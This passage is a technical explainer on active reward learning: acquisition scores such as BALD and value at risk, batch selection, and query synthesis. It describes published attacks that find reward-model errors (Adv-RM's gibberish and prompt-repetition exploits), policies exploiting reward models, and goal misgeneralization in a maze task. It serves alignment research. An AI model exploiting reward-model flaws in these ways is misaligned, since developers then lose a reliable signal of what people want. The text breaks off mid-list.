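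This is a small test of reward learning. The game had one obvious ambiguity, and the new levels constantly exposed it by placing the coin at random. The ACE agents also had extra training on the new levels, which the standard agent did not, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the better reward. Other researchers also cannot check how the two hypotheses arose, because the paper does not publish the algorithm.

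Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, tested the selection stage on language reward models. Their method, HyRe, puts many heads on one network, trains them all on the same preferences, and uses a few new comparisons to weight each head. The weight is proportional to e^(−errors), so after five comparisons a head with no errors has about 20 times the weight of a head with three. Counting errors this way limits the damage from one mistaken label. The 100 heads added only 550,000 parameters to a network of 2 billion. Across 32 tasks that involved adapting to particular users' preferences, HyRe improved accuracy by 20%.

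HyRe does not train its heads to disagree, but makes them differ by adding fixed random networks to their outputs. The researchers acknowledge that the heads may still become too similar. Such an ensemble can also miss much of a preference that a network could learn. On judgments about which reply was less harmful, the evenly weighted ensemble was 50.9% accurate, and the weighting HyRe found using examples of those judgments raised this to 57.7%. A model fine-tuned on the same kind of judgments reached 73.3%.

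## Scoring disagreement

Developers who have several reward hypotheses need a rule for deciding which questions to send to a person. Picking the replies whose scores vary most across hypotheses works badly, because reward functions can give very different scores and still lead to the same behaviour.

### Differences that have no consequence

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward functions r(x, y) and r(x, y) + C(x) predict the same choices, where C(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt. C could be 10 for questions about ibuprofen and −300 for questions about sunburn, since raters never compare replies to different prompts. In the earlier example, one head scored a pair of replies 12 and 10, and the other scored them 2 and 0. The variance of the heads' scores (the average squared distance from the mean) is 25 for each reply, but the variance of their predicted preferences is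 0 because both heads give the first reply a 0.88 probability of being preferred.

Eisenstein and colleagues point out that these constants also make the minimum or median of an ensemble's scores meaningless. With the penalty described earlier, which settles the constants, training amounts to minimising

loss = −E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))] + η E[(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²],

where y⁺ is the reply the rater preferred, y⁻ is the other reply and η is a small positive number. (Their paper prints the penalty with a plus sign in an objective to be maximised, where it needs a minus.) The prediction error depends only on the difference between the two scores, and the penalty only on their sum. Reward models trained on ratings of single replies don't need the penalty, because a rating already fixes the level of the score.

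Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number also leaves the ranking of behaviours unchanged, but it changes the predicted probabilities. If A puts the better reply 2 points ahead, it predicts that people will choose it 88% of the time, while a copy of A with doubled rewards predicts 98%. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which differences between reward functions various kinds of human data can reveal. They found that noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones, because how often people choose the worse option shows how far apart the two options are, while error-free choices show only their order. This result assumes unlimited data and noise of exactly the Bradley–Terry form.

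The scale of the rewards has some effect in practice, because developers often train a chatbot with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. Doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving that penalty.

Potential-based shaping is a less obvious harmless change. It applies to tasks with several steps, and Skalse and colleagues credit it to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), who proved that it never changes which policies are best. It picks a number Φ(s) for each situation s, called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a:

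R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose a robot carrying a mug starts three steps from a table, and the shaping adds a point for each step towards the table and subtracts one for each step away. Without discounting, the direct route gains 3 points. A route with one step back and four forward also gains 3 points, as does every other route that ends at the table, so the shaping gives the robot no reason to prefer one over another. A chatbot's reply can be treated as a task with a single step, and there shaping only adds a constant for each prompt.

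Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of complete paths cannot reveal shaping if all the starting situations have the same potential. Comparisons of path fragments can still reveal it. If R₁ rewards only arrival at the table, it gives the same score to a clip of the robot approaching the table and a clip of it standing still, while R₂ scores the approach higher. Two hypotheses that would lead the robot to behave the same way can therefore disagree about short clips like those Christiano and colleagues showed to contractors, and asking about such a clip would waste a question.

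Some differences between reward functions are harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose an action leads to carpet or tiles with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 point for carpet and −1 for tiles, and another gives 0 for both. Their expected values are equal, so expert demonstrations cannot distinguish them. But in a building with only carpet, they differ by a point each time the action is taken. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of outcomes change in enough situations, a reward function learned from demonstrations can be almost arbitrary in the new environment.

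The differences between A, B, W and L are not harmless in any of these ways, because the four hypotheses rank replies differently.

### Four questions, five scores

Calculating disagreement from predicted preferences removes the constants automatically. Let p_k be the probability that hypothesis k gives to a person choosing the first reply, and p̄ the average over the hypotheses. Uncertainty about an answer can be measured by its entropy,

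h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. Five scores in common use are:

- Entropy of the average prediction: h(p̄). Ranking questions this way is plain uncertainty sampling.
- Volume removal: 1 − p̄² − (1 − p̄)².
- Vote entropy: h(v), where v is the share of hypotheses that favour the first reply.
- Variance of the predicted preference: the average of (p_k − p̄)².
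- Mutual information: h(p̄) minus the average of h(p_k).

Suppose the four hypotheses are equally likely, and each predicts a choice with 95% probability when its property separates the two replies. A 95% probability requires a lead of about 3 points, instead of the 2 used earlier. The candidate questions are four pairs of replies.

- P sets a correct, curt, short reply against a false, warm, long one that the rater knows to be false.
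- Q contains two replies that are equally accurate, believable, warm and long.
- R sets a correct, warm, short reply against a false, curt, long one that the rater knows to be false.
- S sets the correct dose of a drug against a wrong dose that the rater believes to be correct, in replies of equal warmth and length.

| Pair | A | B | W | L | Entropy of average | Volume removal | Vote entropy | Variance | Mutual information |
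|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| S | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.36 |

(For the vote entropy, a hypothesis at exactly 0.5 counts as half a vote for each reply.)

Plain uncertainty sampling scores P and Q the same because the average prediction is 0.5 for both. But in P the hypotheses contradict each other, while in Q they all predict 0.5, so no answer would favour any of them. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) describe how uncertainty sampling can go wrong in classification by repeatedly choosing inputs near the boundary between two classes or inputs with very noisy labels.

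*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in a simulated grid with a "jail" square that an agent can never leave. All actions in the jail have the same result, so the expert's next action there is completely unpredictable. One method ranked starting squares by uncertainty about the expert's actions, so it chose the jail as the start of every demonstration and learned nothing.

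Volume removal has the same fault. Each answer multiplies a hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis gave that answer. Volume removal is the total weight a question's answer is expected to remove before the weights are rescaled. An answer to P removes half the total, nearly all of it from two hypotheses. An answer to Q also removes half, but it does so by halving every weight, so rescaling restores the original weights. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that a question with identical options achieves the highest possible volume removal. They believed the method had worked in earlier robotics research only because the search for questions usually stopped at a local maximum before reaching one of these useless questions.

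Vote entropy depends on which reply each hypothesis favours, not how strongly. If two hypotheses gave the first reply 51% and two gave it 49%, the vote entropy would be 1 bit, the same as for P, but the mutual information would be only 0.0003 bits. Small ensembles make the score even coarser. With three members, every pair they disagree on splits 2–1 and so gets the same score.

Votes are still popular because any ensemble can supply them. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes ensemble disagreement as the most common score for neural reward models, and mutual information as the state of the art for reward functions with few parameters. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) defines disagreement as v(1 − v), which ranks questions in the same order as vote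 entropy, and reports that this score did better than mutual information in its tests.

The variance of the predicted preference takes confidence into account. It is closely related to volume removal, because

p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of p_k + average of p_k(1 − p_k),

and volume removal is twice the left-hand side. The last term is the uncertainty that would remain even if one of the hypotheses were known to be right. Subtracting it separates P from Q.

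### Mutual information

Mutual information corrects entropy in a similar way, by subtracting the average entropy of the individual hypotheses' predictions from the entropy of their average prediction. Houlsby and colleagues call this method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). The average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit for both P and Q. Each hypothesis is nearly certain about P, with an entropy of 0.29 bits, so P scores 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. Each hypothesis has an entropy of 1 bit for Q, so Q scores zero.

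The result is also the expected reduction in uncertainty about the hypotheses from the rater's answer. Four equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 2 bits. If the rater picks the short reply in P, the weights become 47.5% each for A and B and 2.5% each for W and L, which have an entropy of 1.29 bits. The other answer swaps the weights between the two pairs and gives the same entropy, so either answer reduces the entropy by 0.71 bits.

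Calculating the score from predictions takes much less computation than updating the hypotheses for every possible answer. For 10,000 candidate pairs with two answers each, the direct method would need 20,000 hypothetical updates, while the method of Houlsby and colleagues needs only the current posterior. An ensemble can substitute for the posterior. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) used three networks to teach a robot arm and limited each network's reward for a situation to between −1 and 1, which keeps one network's scores from being far larger than the others'.

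Mutual information ranks R second, even though only L's prediction differs from the others and the only question is whether length matters. S ranks third. A and B make opposite predictions for it, while W and L predict no preference. Of the four pairs, only S could distinguish A from B, but a rater who cannot see the error will pick the wrong dose.

Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's score, for example for the time a person needs to answer, and show that the learner should stop when no remaining question scores higher than its penalty. The penalty has to be in bits. If it is 0.4 bits for every question, P and R are worth asking and S is not. They also argue that picking the best question at each step, without planning ahead, comes close to the most informative sequence. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues,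 2024), which Bıyık later co-wrote, says that no theoretical guarantee is known for this strategy.

### Information that changes no behaviour

A question can have positive mutual information even if the answer makes no difference to the policy. Suppose the only two hypotheses are A and a copy of A with doubled rewards, and the probability that a person chooses the better reply is 0.88 under A and 0.98 under the copy. The mutual information is 0.03 bits because people's error rate would eventually show which scale is right, but both hypotheses rank every pair of replies the same way.

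Houlsby and colleagues provide a version of the score for models with nuisance parameters, which are parameters that developers don't care about. It averages the predictions over those parameters before calculating the entropies. Treating scale as a nuisance parameter reduces the 0.03 bits to zero. Developers have to say in advance which parameters don't matter, which is easy for scale but much harder for the weights inside a neural network.

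Ellis and colleagues ask developers to specify instead which reward functions count as similar. Their function f(w, w′) is high when the reward functions w and w′ would behave alike in the situations where the developers plan to use them. The score for a question is

Σ_q E[P(q | w) P(q | w′) f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | w″)],

where q runs over the possible answers and w, w′ and w″ are random draws from the current posterior. The formula gives the expected similarity of two hypotheses drawn after the person has answered. It includes mutual information as a special case, with the log of a hypothesis's updated probability in place of f.

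Suppose the assistant chooses only between warm, long replies and curt, short ones, so W and L lead to the same behaviour. Let f be 1 for two hypotheses that behave alike and 0 otherwise. Before any question, two randomly drawn hypotheses behave alike 37.5% of the time. After an answer, the expected figure is 68% for P, 48% for S, 47% for R and still 37.5% for Q. S overtakes R because part of the information in R separates L from W, a distinction that no longer affects behaviour.

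In one experiment, Ellis and colleagues drew questions from a forum where people ask vets for advice, then tested the learned idea of good writing on a philosophy forum. They simulated people's answers and described each comment by features such as readability and sentiment. Scores based on similarity in the target forum did better than mutual information. The method requires samples from a posterior, and they left extending it to large neural networks for future work.

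### Regret and value at risk

Similarity functions can treat a fatal error and a trivial one alike. Regret measures how much is lost by acting on the wrong reward function. Ellis and colleagues describe a score by Wilde and co-authors that considers two hypotheses at a time, a and b, and finds the best behaviour under each, ξ_a and ξ_b. The score is

P(a) P(b) × [R_a(ξ_a) − R_a(ξ_b) + R_b(ξ_b) − R_b(ξ_a)].

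The bracket adds the loss from the robot following b when a is right to the loss from following a when b is right. The person compares ξ_a with ξ_b for the pair of hypotheses with the highest score. Hypotheses that lead to the same behaviour score zero, however different their parameters. However, finding the optimal behaviour for each hypothesis can take a lot of computation.

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) measures the regret of the policy that the robot would use. Its algorithm, ActiveVaR, learns from demonstrations as follows.

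1. Sample reward functions from the posterior.
2. Take the most probable reward function and find its best policy, π.
3. For each situation s and sampled reward function R, calculate the loss V*_R(s) − V^π_R(s), the expected total reward of the best policy for R minus that of π.
4. Sort the losses for each situation and take a high quantile, such as the 95th percentile. This is the value at risk.
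5. Ask the person what to do in the situation with the highest value at risk, and update the posterior.
6. Stop when the highest value at risk falls below a threshold ε.

Brown and colleagues illustrate the difference between ActiveVaR and uncertainty sampling with a grid of coloured squares. After the robot has seen one demonstration, both methods first select the same square on the right-hand side to query. Uncertainty sampling then selects another square next to a blue one. But a robot that starts anywhere on that side has to cross blue, so uncertainty about blue's reward does not worsen its performance. ActiveVaR instead selects a square next to a yellow square that the robot could avoid.

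The threshold is an amount of lost reward, so developers can decide how much loss to accept before they let the robot act. They can also have the robot demonstrate a path and ask the person to mark the good and bad parts. In tests of this version, an earlier method based on information gain learned more from each path than ActiveVaR did, but it took 866 seconds to choose a path, while ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds.

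The four pairs show how stakes can change the order. Suppose the developers have trained the assistant on L, and a doctor has rated the harm of each bad reply. The wrong dose in S is rated 100 because it could kill the patient, the ibuprofen advice in P is rated 10 because it could cause bleeding, and the advice in R is rated 1 because it is about where to keep cough sweets. The assistant gives the long reply in P and R. The replies in S are equally long, so it could give either one. Suppose it gives the wrong dose.

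| Pair | Loss under A | Loss under B | Loss under W | Loss under L | Average loss | 95% value at risk | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 100 | 0.36 |
| P | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0.71 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

S moves from third place to first, and R drops to third. The choice of quantile also matters. At 70%, the value at risk for S is zero because three of the four hypotheses, with 75% of the weight, predict no loss. Developers who worry about rare disasters therefore need a high quantile, but a high quantile also gives more influence to implausible hypotheses that predict enormous losses.

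The doctor's numbers could not have come from the preference comparisons. In P, R and S, a hypothesis that clearly favours one reply scores it about 3 points higher, whether a mistake would be fatal or inconvenient. People may avoid both mistakes about equally reliably, so their choices are weak evidence of how much worse the fatal one is. Regret also depends on the scale of each hypothesis's rewards. Adding a constant to the rewards has no effect because it cancels in the subtraction, but a hypothesis with rewards ten times as large has losses ten times as large and can dominate the ranking.

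### Choosing questions in batches

All these scores assume that the hypotheses are updated after each answer. Retraining a large ensemble that often takes too long, so developers usually collect answers in batches. *BatchBALD* (2019) explains that earlier applications of BALD filled each batch with the inputs that had the highest individual scores, which maximises the sum of those scores.

This tends to fill the batch with near-duplicates. If P scores highest, the same pair with naproxen in place of ibuprofen will score about as high, and so will fifty other rewordings. Any one of them would be informative as the next question, but once the rater has answered it, the others add little. Summing their scores therefore counts the same information repeatedly. The alternative is to calculate the mutual information between the hypotheses and all the answers together.

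| Batch | Sum of separate scores | Information from both answers together |
|---|---|---|
| P and a rewording of P | 1.43 bits | 0.88 bits |
| P and R | 1.28 bits | 1.11 bits |
| P and S | 1.07 bits | 1.07 bits |

Ranking by the sum would choose P and its rewording, which is the worst batch of the three. The answer to the rewording adds only 0.17 bits, mostly by checking whether the first answer was a slip. Adding more rewordings could never raise the batch's total above 1 bit, because they all only separate A and B from W and L. P and S overlap so little that their joint information equals the sum.

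*BatchBALD* scores the batch jointly and builds it one input at a time, each time adding the input that most increases the joint information. An exact calculation must consider every combination of answers. Ten comparisons have 1,024 combinations and a hundred have about 10³⁰, so larger batches require sampling.

Other remedies take less computation and don't use joint information. Developers can group the highest-scoring candidates by similarity of prompts and replies and take one from each group, or select candidates at random with probabilities that rise with their scores. Grouping works only if the measure of similarity reflects what the hypotheses disagree about. Two questions about different drugs may look unrelated but test the same thing, while P and R could concern the same drug. Bıyık and colleagues note that batch methods developed for volume removal also work with mutual information.

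Zhou and Biyik reduce the need for batches by making updates cheap. They train a reward network on a small initial dataset and record how its weights change. From this record they extract a few directions in which the weights moved most, and then describe every network as

θ(z) = Az + θ*,

where θ* is the trained network's list of weights, A contains the directions, and z is a short list of numbers that says how far to move along each one. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, updates a bell-shaped distribution over z. Sampling values of z and converting them into networks gives as many hypotheses as the developers want, without training each one separately, and they can use these samples to calculate mutual information.

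But every sampled network lies along the chosen directions. If the initial training moved the weights mainly towards rewarding length, the samples may differ only in how they reward length. Mutual information would then be low even for questions about accuracy. Zhou and Biyik also tested random directions, which do not depend on the initial training.

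## Finding inputs on which hypotheses diverge

An acquisition score can rank the ibuprofen question first only if that question is already among the candidates. Developers can get candidates from four sources.

| Source | Main cost | What it can miss | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pool of recorded behaviour | Scoring the pool | Anything absent from the recordings | Real, though perhaps from another task |
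| The current policy's behaviour | Running the policy, including any damage it does | Situations the policy does not reach | Exactly what the policy does now |
| Inputs synthesised by an optimiser | A model of the environment | Whatever that model cannot represent | Adjustable, from ordinary to impossible |
| A policy trained to seek disagreement | Extra reinforcement learning | Replies that training never finds | Often strange, unless a penalty keeps them ordinary |

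DivDis and D-BAT depend on their unlabelled target data in much the same way.

### Recorded and current behaviour

Shin and colleagues used a fixed pool of old recordings. Their algorithm draws random pairs of clips, scores them and shows the highest-scoring pair to a person. The questions are safe to ask because they require no new behaviour, and the search can stop at any time and use the best pair found so far. In one test, the recordings showed a simulated robot moving between random points in an open maze. The robot learned from people's choices to circle the maze anticlockwise, although no recording contained a full circle. A pool can therefore work without containing the desired behaviour if it contains pieces worth comparing. The pool's size still matters. In a pilot study with six people, each person's pool held only 100 questions, and combining the pools gave better results than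 most people's answers did separately.

Christiano and colleagues instead asked about clips of the current policy, which keeps the questions relevant as the policy changes. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) shows that such questions can miss states the policy rarely visits. In one simulation, an agent has to reach a goal on a flat map while avoiding a trap in the upper right corner. During training it starts in the lower left and hardly ever goes near the trap, so the user gets no questions about it. When the researchers moved the starting point to the upper right, an agent trained on questions about its own behaviour never completed the task and fell into the trap 75% of the time. When the starting point stayed the same, these questions worked at least as well as synthesised ones.

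### Synthesising questions with ReQueST

Reddy and colleagues propose an alternative called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), which builds paths that the agent has never taken.

1. Record an agent acting at random, and use the recordings to train a generative model of the environment. The model gives a probability p(τ) to any path τ, based on how plausible its starting point is and whether each action would lead to the next situation.
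2. Search for the path with the highest value of J(τ) + λ log p(τ), where J is an acquisition score and λ sets how much plausibility counts.
3. Ask the user to label each step of the path as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Retrain an ensemble of four reward networks on all the labels, and repeat.

One choice of J is the mutual information described earlier, averaged over the steps of the path. ReQueST also builds paths that maximize predicted reward, paths that minimize it, and paths that differ most from earlier ones.

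The high-reward paths can expose a mistake even when the networks agree. On the flat map, the first demonstrations ran from neutral ground up and to the right into the goal. The reward model extrapolated high reward further in that direction, so the first high-reward questions were about the far corner, which the user labelled neutral. The disagreement questions later clustered around the edges of the goal and the trap, where the answers refined the learned shape of each.

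ReQueST's reward model learned to recognise every unsafe position in the test data without the agent entering the trap, and the resulting agent always avoided it. But the search was easy because the researchers supplied the correct rules of movement and set λ to zero, which let the optimiser place the agent anywhere on the map. The users were also simulated and knew the true reward perfectly.

The generative model also had an advantage in a test on handwritten digits. It had trained on all ten digits, while the first labelled images showed only 5 to 9 and the test images showed 0 to 4. A generative model trained only on 5 to 9 would have had little basis for drawing a 2. In a car-racing game, where the generative model had to learn from images, ReQueST worked best when every path strictly followed the learned rules of movement. Looser settings gave higher acquisition scores but produced clips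 that were hard to interpret. Reddy and colleagues consider the need for a generative model the method's main practical limitation, although developers can reuse one model for many tasks.

### Adv-RM

For chatbots, a language model can already generate plausible replies, so developers can train it to look for disagreement directly. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, do this with a method called Adv-RM. It attacks a target reward model, R₁, with the help of a second one, R₂. For each prompt x, reinforcement learning trains a generator to write a reply y that maximises

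R₁(x, y) − cR₂(x, y), provided that R₁(x, y) > T(x).

T(x) is the target's average score for ordinary replies to the prompt, and any reply that scores below it earns a much lower reward. Both models' scores are rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The weight c on the second model's score, which the researchers set between 8 and 12, keeps the generator from finding replies that both models score positively but by different amounts. Suppose one reply scores 6 on the target model and 2 on the second model, and another scores 1 and −2. With simple subtraction, the first reply ranks higher, with 4 against 3. With c = 10, the first reply gets 6 − 20 = −14 and the second gets 1 + 20 = 21. In the researchers' tests with a simulated judge, giving the two models equal weight cut the success rate from 93% to 16%.

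They then attacked three leading reward models and had four people check 50 pairs of replies per method. An attack succeeded if the target scored one reply higher and people preferred the other. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary policy on each target for three times the training time that gave the best results, which amounts to searching the policy's own behaviour.

| Target | Example of a flaw that Adv-RM found | Adv-RM | Overtrained policy |
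|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion weights | High scores for repeating the prompt | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | High scores for gibberish inside a long reply | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | High scores for missing punctuation | 79% | 18% |

The overtrained policy often wrote good replies with minor quirks, such as too much formatting, so its behaviour revealed few of the targets' errors.

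Adv-RM pairs each adversarial reply it finds with an ordinary reply that the target reward model scored above average, and automatically labels the ordinary one as better, without human review. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data, retrained the reward model and repeated the attack. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, and policies could train on the new reward model for up to three times as many steps before exploiting its errors. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

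Automatic labels are reasonable for gibberish, but they are correct only if the second model is right whenever the two disagree. If the target were A and the second model W, the generator would produce accurate, curt replies, such as the true one about ibuprofen. Adv-RM would label them as worse, which would train the reward model to reward accuracy less. The developers would have to show these replies to a person to resolve the ambiguity.

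The objective also limits what the generator can find. A reply that both models overrate receives little or no reward because of the large weight on R₂, so training moves the generator away from such replies.

### Disagreement as a game

Adv-RM varies only one reply in the pair. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) trains two language models, one to write each reply. The leader answers a prompt, and the follower reads the prompt and the answer and writes an alternative. Five preference models then each predict the probability that a person would prefer the leader's reply. The follower is trained to raise the variance of these five predictions, and the leader to lower it. This setup is a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds.

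Both players also incur a penalty for moving away from the model they started as, which does the job of the plausibility term in ReQueST. Formenti and colleagues prove that the follower's ideal strategy is

ω(y′ | x, y) ∝ ω_ref(y′ | x, y) × exp(u(x, y, y′) / τ),

where ω_ref is the starting model, u is the disagreement score and τ is the strength of the penalty. The researchers set u to four times the variance and τ to 0.0005. If one reply's score is 0.01 higher than the rest, the formula multiplies its relative probability by e²⁰, or about 485 million. A reply that the starting model would write once in a million attempts would become almost certain. Real training only approximates this ideal, but the formula shows how a search can reach replies that sampling would practically never produce.

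The experiments were small. Both players started from a model with 1.5 billion weights and trained on 2,000 prompts. Another language model acted as the judge and supplied the "correct" preferences. A pair counted as a candidate if its variance would put it in the top 10% of pairs written by the untrained models, and as an error if the ensemble's average prediction contradicted the judge.

| | Untrained models | Trained players |
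|---|---|---|
| Pairs that were candidates | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Pairs that were both candidates and errors | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| Errors among all pairs | 34.3% | 19.4% |
| Errors among candidates | about 44% | 29.7% |

The 44% follows from the first two rows. Training more than doubled the number of high-disagreement errors per generated pair, but labeling an untrained candidate was more likely to reveal an error. Some of those errors were close calls, and the gap narrows to roughly 26% against 21% if we count only cases where at least 80% of the judge's verdicts were the same. Since generating text is usually much cheaper than asking a person, developers might do better to generate 3.4 times as many ordinary pairs and keep the top tenth. The trained players have a bigger advantage in finding extreme disagreement, reaching the top 1% threshold 11 times as often.

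The pairs were at least more natural than Adv-RM's gibberish. One prompt is a word problem about how many packs of 30 utensils, split equally among knives, forks and spoons, someone must buy to get 50 spoons. The leader reaches the right answer, 5, through a page of muddled reasoning, while the follower gives the wrong answer, 17, in a short reply. Training the leader may have helped keep the follower's replies sensible. On an instruction-following test, the follower satisfied every instruction in 35% of prompts, compared with 28% when trained against a fixed leader.

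Searching also requires a more robust acquisition score than ranking does. Of the scores Formenti and colleagues tried on a fixed set of comparisons, the closeness of the ensemble's average prediction to 50% detected errors best. Errors made up 47.5% of the top tenth of pairs ranked by this score, compared with 40.6% when ranked by variance. But this is uncertainty sampling, so in a search a follower could maximise the score by copying the leader's reply word for word, which variance does not reward.

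The researchers did not retrain the preference models on the errors they found, so whether this would make the models more reliable remains untested.

### Environments where a goal and its proxy separate

The same kind of search can look for whole environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse that should find cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" works nearly as well as "go to the cheese". If total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the two goals conflict in a share α of the mazes, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most α in reward on average. When α is tiny, ordinary training therefore penalizes this behavior only weakly.

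Their alternative adds an adversary that picks mazes where the mouse has high regret, meaning its reward falls far short of the best possible. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is far from the corner, so the adversary shows it more of those mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its reward is also within ε of the best possible in any mixture of the available mazes.

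In the experiments, ordinary training taught the agent the right goal only once conflicting mazes made up about 10% of the total in two games and 1% in a third. The strongest adversary, which also edited mazes and calculated regret exactly, kept the agent pursuing the right goal at every non-zero share tested, down to one in 100,000. Estimating regret from the best score achieved so far was less reliable. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, agents rarely scored well by chance in the conflicting mazes, so the estimated regret for those mazes was low. One adversary that used this estimate did worse than training on random mazes.

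All this depends on having a reliable reward in the conflicting mazes. The program awards a point for the cheese wherever it lies, so the adversary can calculate regret without competing hypotheses. Developers with an ambiguous reward don't know the correct reward in those mazes. They could instead search for mazes in which following one hypothesis would cause high regret under another, but a person would have to judge what the mouse should do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases and suggest that future work treat the goal as uncertain there.

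### Why an empty pool is weak evidence

Suppose the medical assistant's developers score 10,000 pairs and find no disagreement. If one pair in 50,000 contains a curt true answer and a warm false one, a random pool of 10,000 has an 82% chance of containing no such pairs. The developers would need about 150,000 random pairs without disagreement to be 95% confident that the rate of disagreement is below one in 50,000.

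Even that bound covers only pairs from the same source. Training a policy on a reward model multiplies each reply's probability by an exponential like the one in the follower's formula, with reward in place of disagreement. A false but comforting reply that is too rare to appear in the pool can therefore become common once the policy trains on W or L, and the stopping rule for query by committee does not cover this case.

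Bukharin and colleagues' results show that the number of errors found in a reward model depends heavily on the search method. In their simulated tests, fewer than 3% of the overtrained policy's attempts produced a seriously bad reply that the target reward model scored above average, compared with more than 90% of Adv-RM's attempts against the same reward model. Developers who had looked only at the overtrained policy's replies would have concluded that the reward model had few serious errors.

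A failed search by a trained adversary is stronger evidence, but it still depends on which inputs the adversary can reach. Abdel Sadek and colleagues removed every conflicting maze from the training distribution, so adversaries that could only replay mazes, or edit them without creating a conflict, could not find any. When the adversary could also move the cheese out of the corner, it created the missing mazes, and the mouse could then learn the intended goal.

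## How many labels disagreement-based selection saves

In the high-low game, twenty answers to questions chosen by a committee were as informative as about 55,000 answers to random questions. Experiments with neural reward models have found much smaller savings, and some have found none. Most of these experiments give every selection rule the same number of labels and compare the results, which shows whether a rule helps but not how many labels random selection would need to match it.

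### Control tasks and games, 2017–2021

Christiano and colleagues compared their selection rule with choosing pairs of clips at random. Under the rule, they drew ten times as many pairs as they needed, had three reward models predict which clip in each pair a person would prefer, and asked about the pairs on which the predictions varied most. A program that knew the true reward gave all the labels, 700 for each of eight simulated robot tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games.

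Gleave and Irving (2022) write in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that disagreement helped in around three quarters of the tasks, or about 11 of the 15. The original paper gives no count of the tasks in which it helped. It calls disagreement-based selection a crude approximation and reports that it made performance worse in some tasks.

Labels were also cheap in these experiments. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari game cost about $25. Halving the number of labels would have saved about $18.

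A program that always prefers the better clip is an unrealistic judge. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with six simulated teachers:

- Oracle always picks the clip with the higher true reward.
- Stoc picks at random, with the odds given by the Bradley–Terry model.
- Mistake gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- Skip declines to answer when neither clip earns enough reward.
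- Equal declares a tie when the two rewards are close.
- Myopic gives more weight to the end of a clip.

The main comparison of selection rules used one task, teaching a simulated four-legged robot to walk, with ten runs per rule. Ensemble disagreement and the entropy of a single model's prediction both beat random selection, but choosing clips to cover as many kinds of behaviour as possible did not. With the Equal teacher and 2,000 questions, the two uncertainty-based rules drew more ties than the others but still produced better walking. A tie is informative because it rules out reward functions that score the two clips very differently.

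Wrong answers hurt performance more than ties did. Across B-Pref's four tasks, the algorithms often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, the simulated teachers that sometimes answer wrongly. Every algorithm in that comparison used disagreement sampling, so the results don't show whether wrong answers would have hurt random sampling less. Later researchers still took B-Pref as a reason to use disagreement sampling. The 2024 paper *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* used it in every experiment because disagreement sampling had reliably produced the best policies in the benchmark.

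### Gleave and Irving's negative result

Researchers had a stronger reason to save labels once they began working with language models. Gleave and Irving estimated that 100,000 comparisons of summaries, at five minutes each, would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

They trained reward models with 417 million weights on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. At each step the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random from a pool of 92,858, picked one and revealed its label, until it had 4,096 labels. They tried four rules, with five random seeds for each:

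- pick a comparison at random
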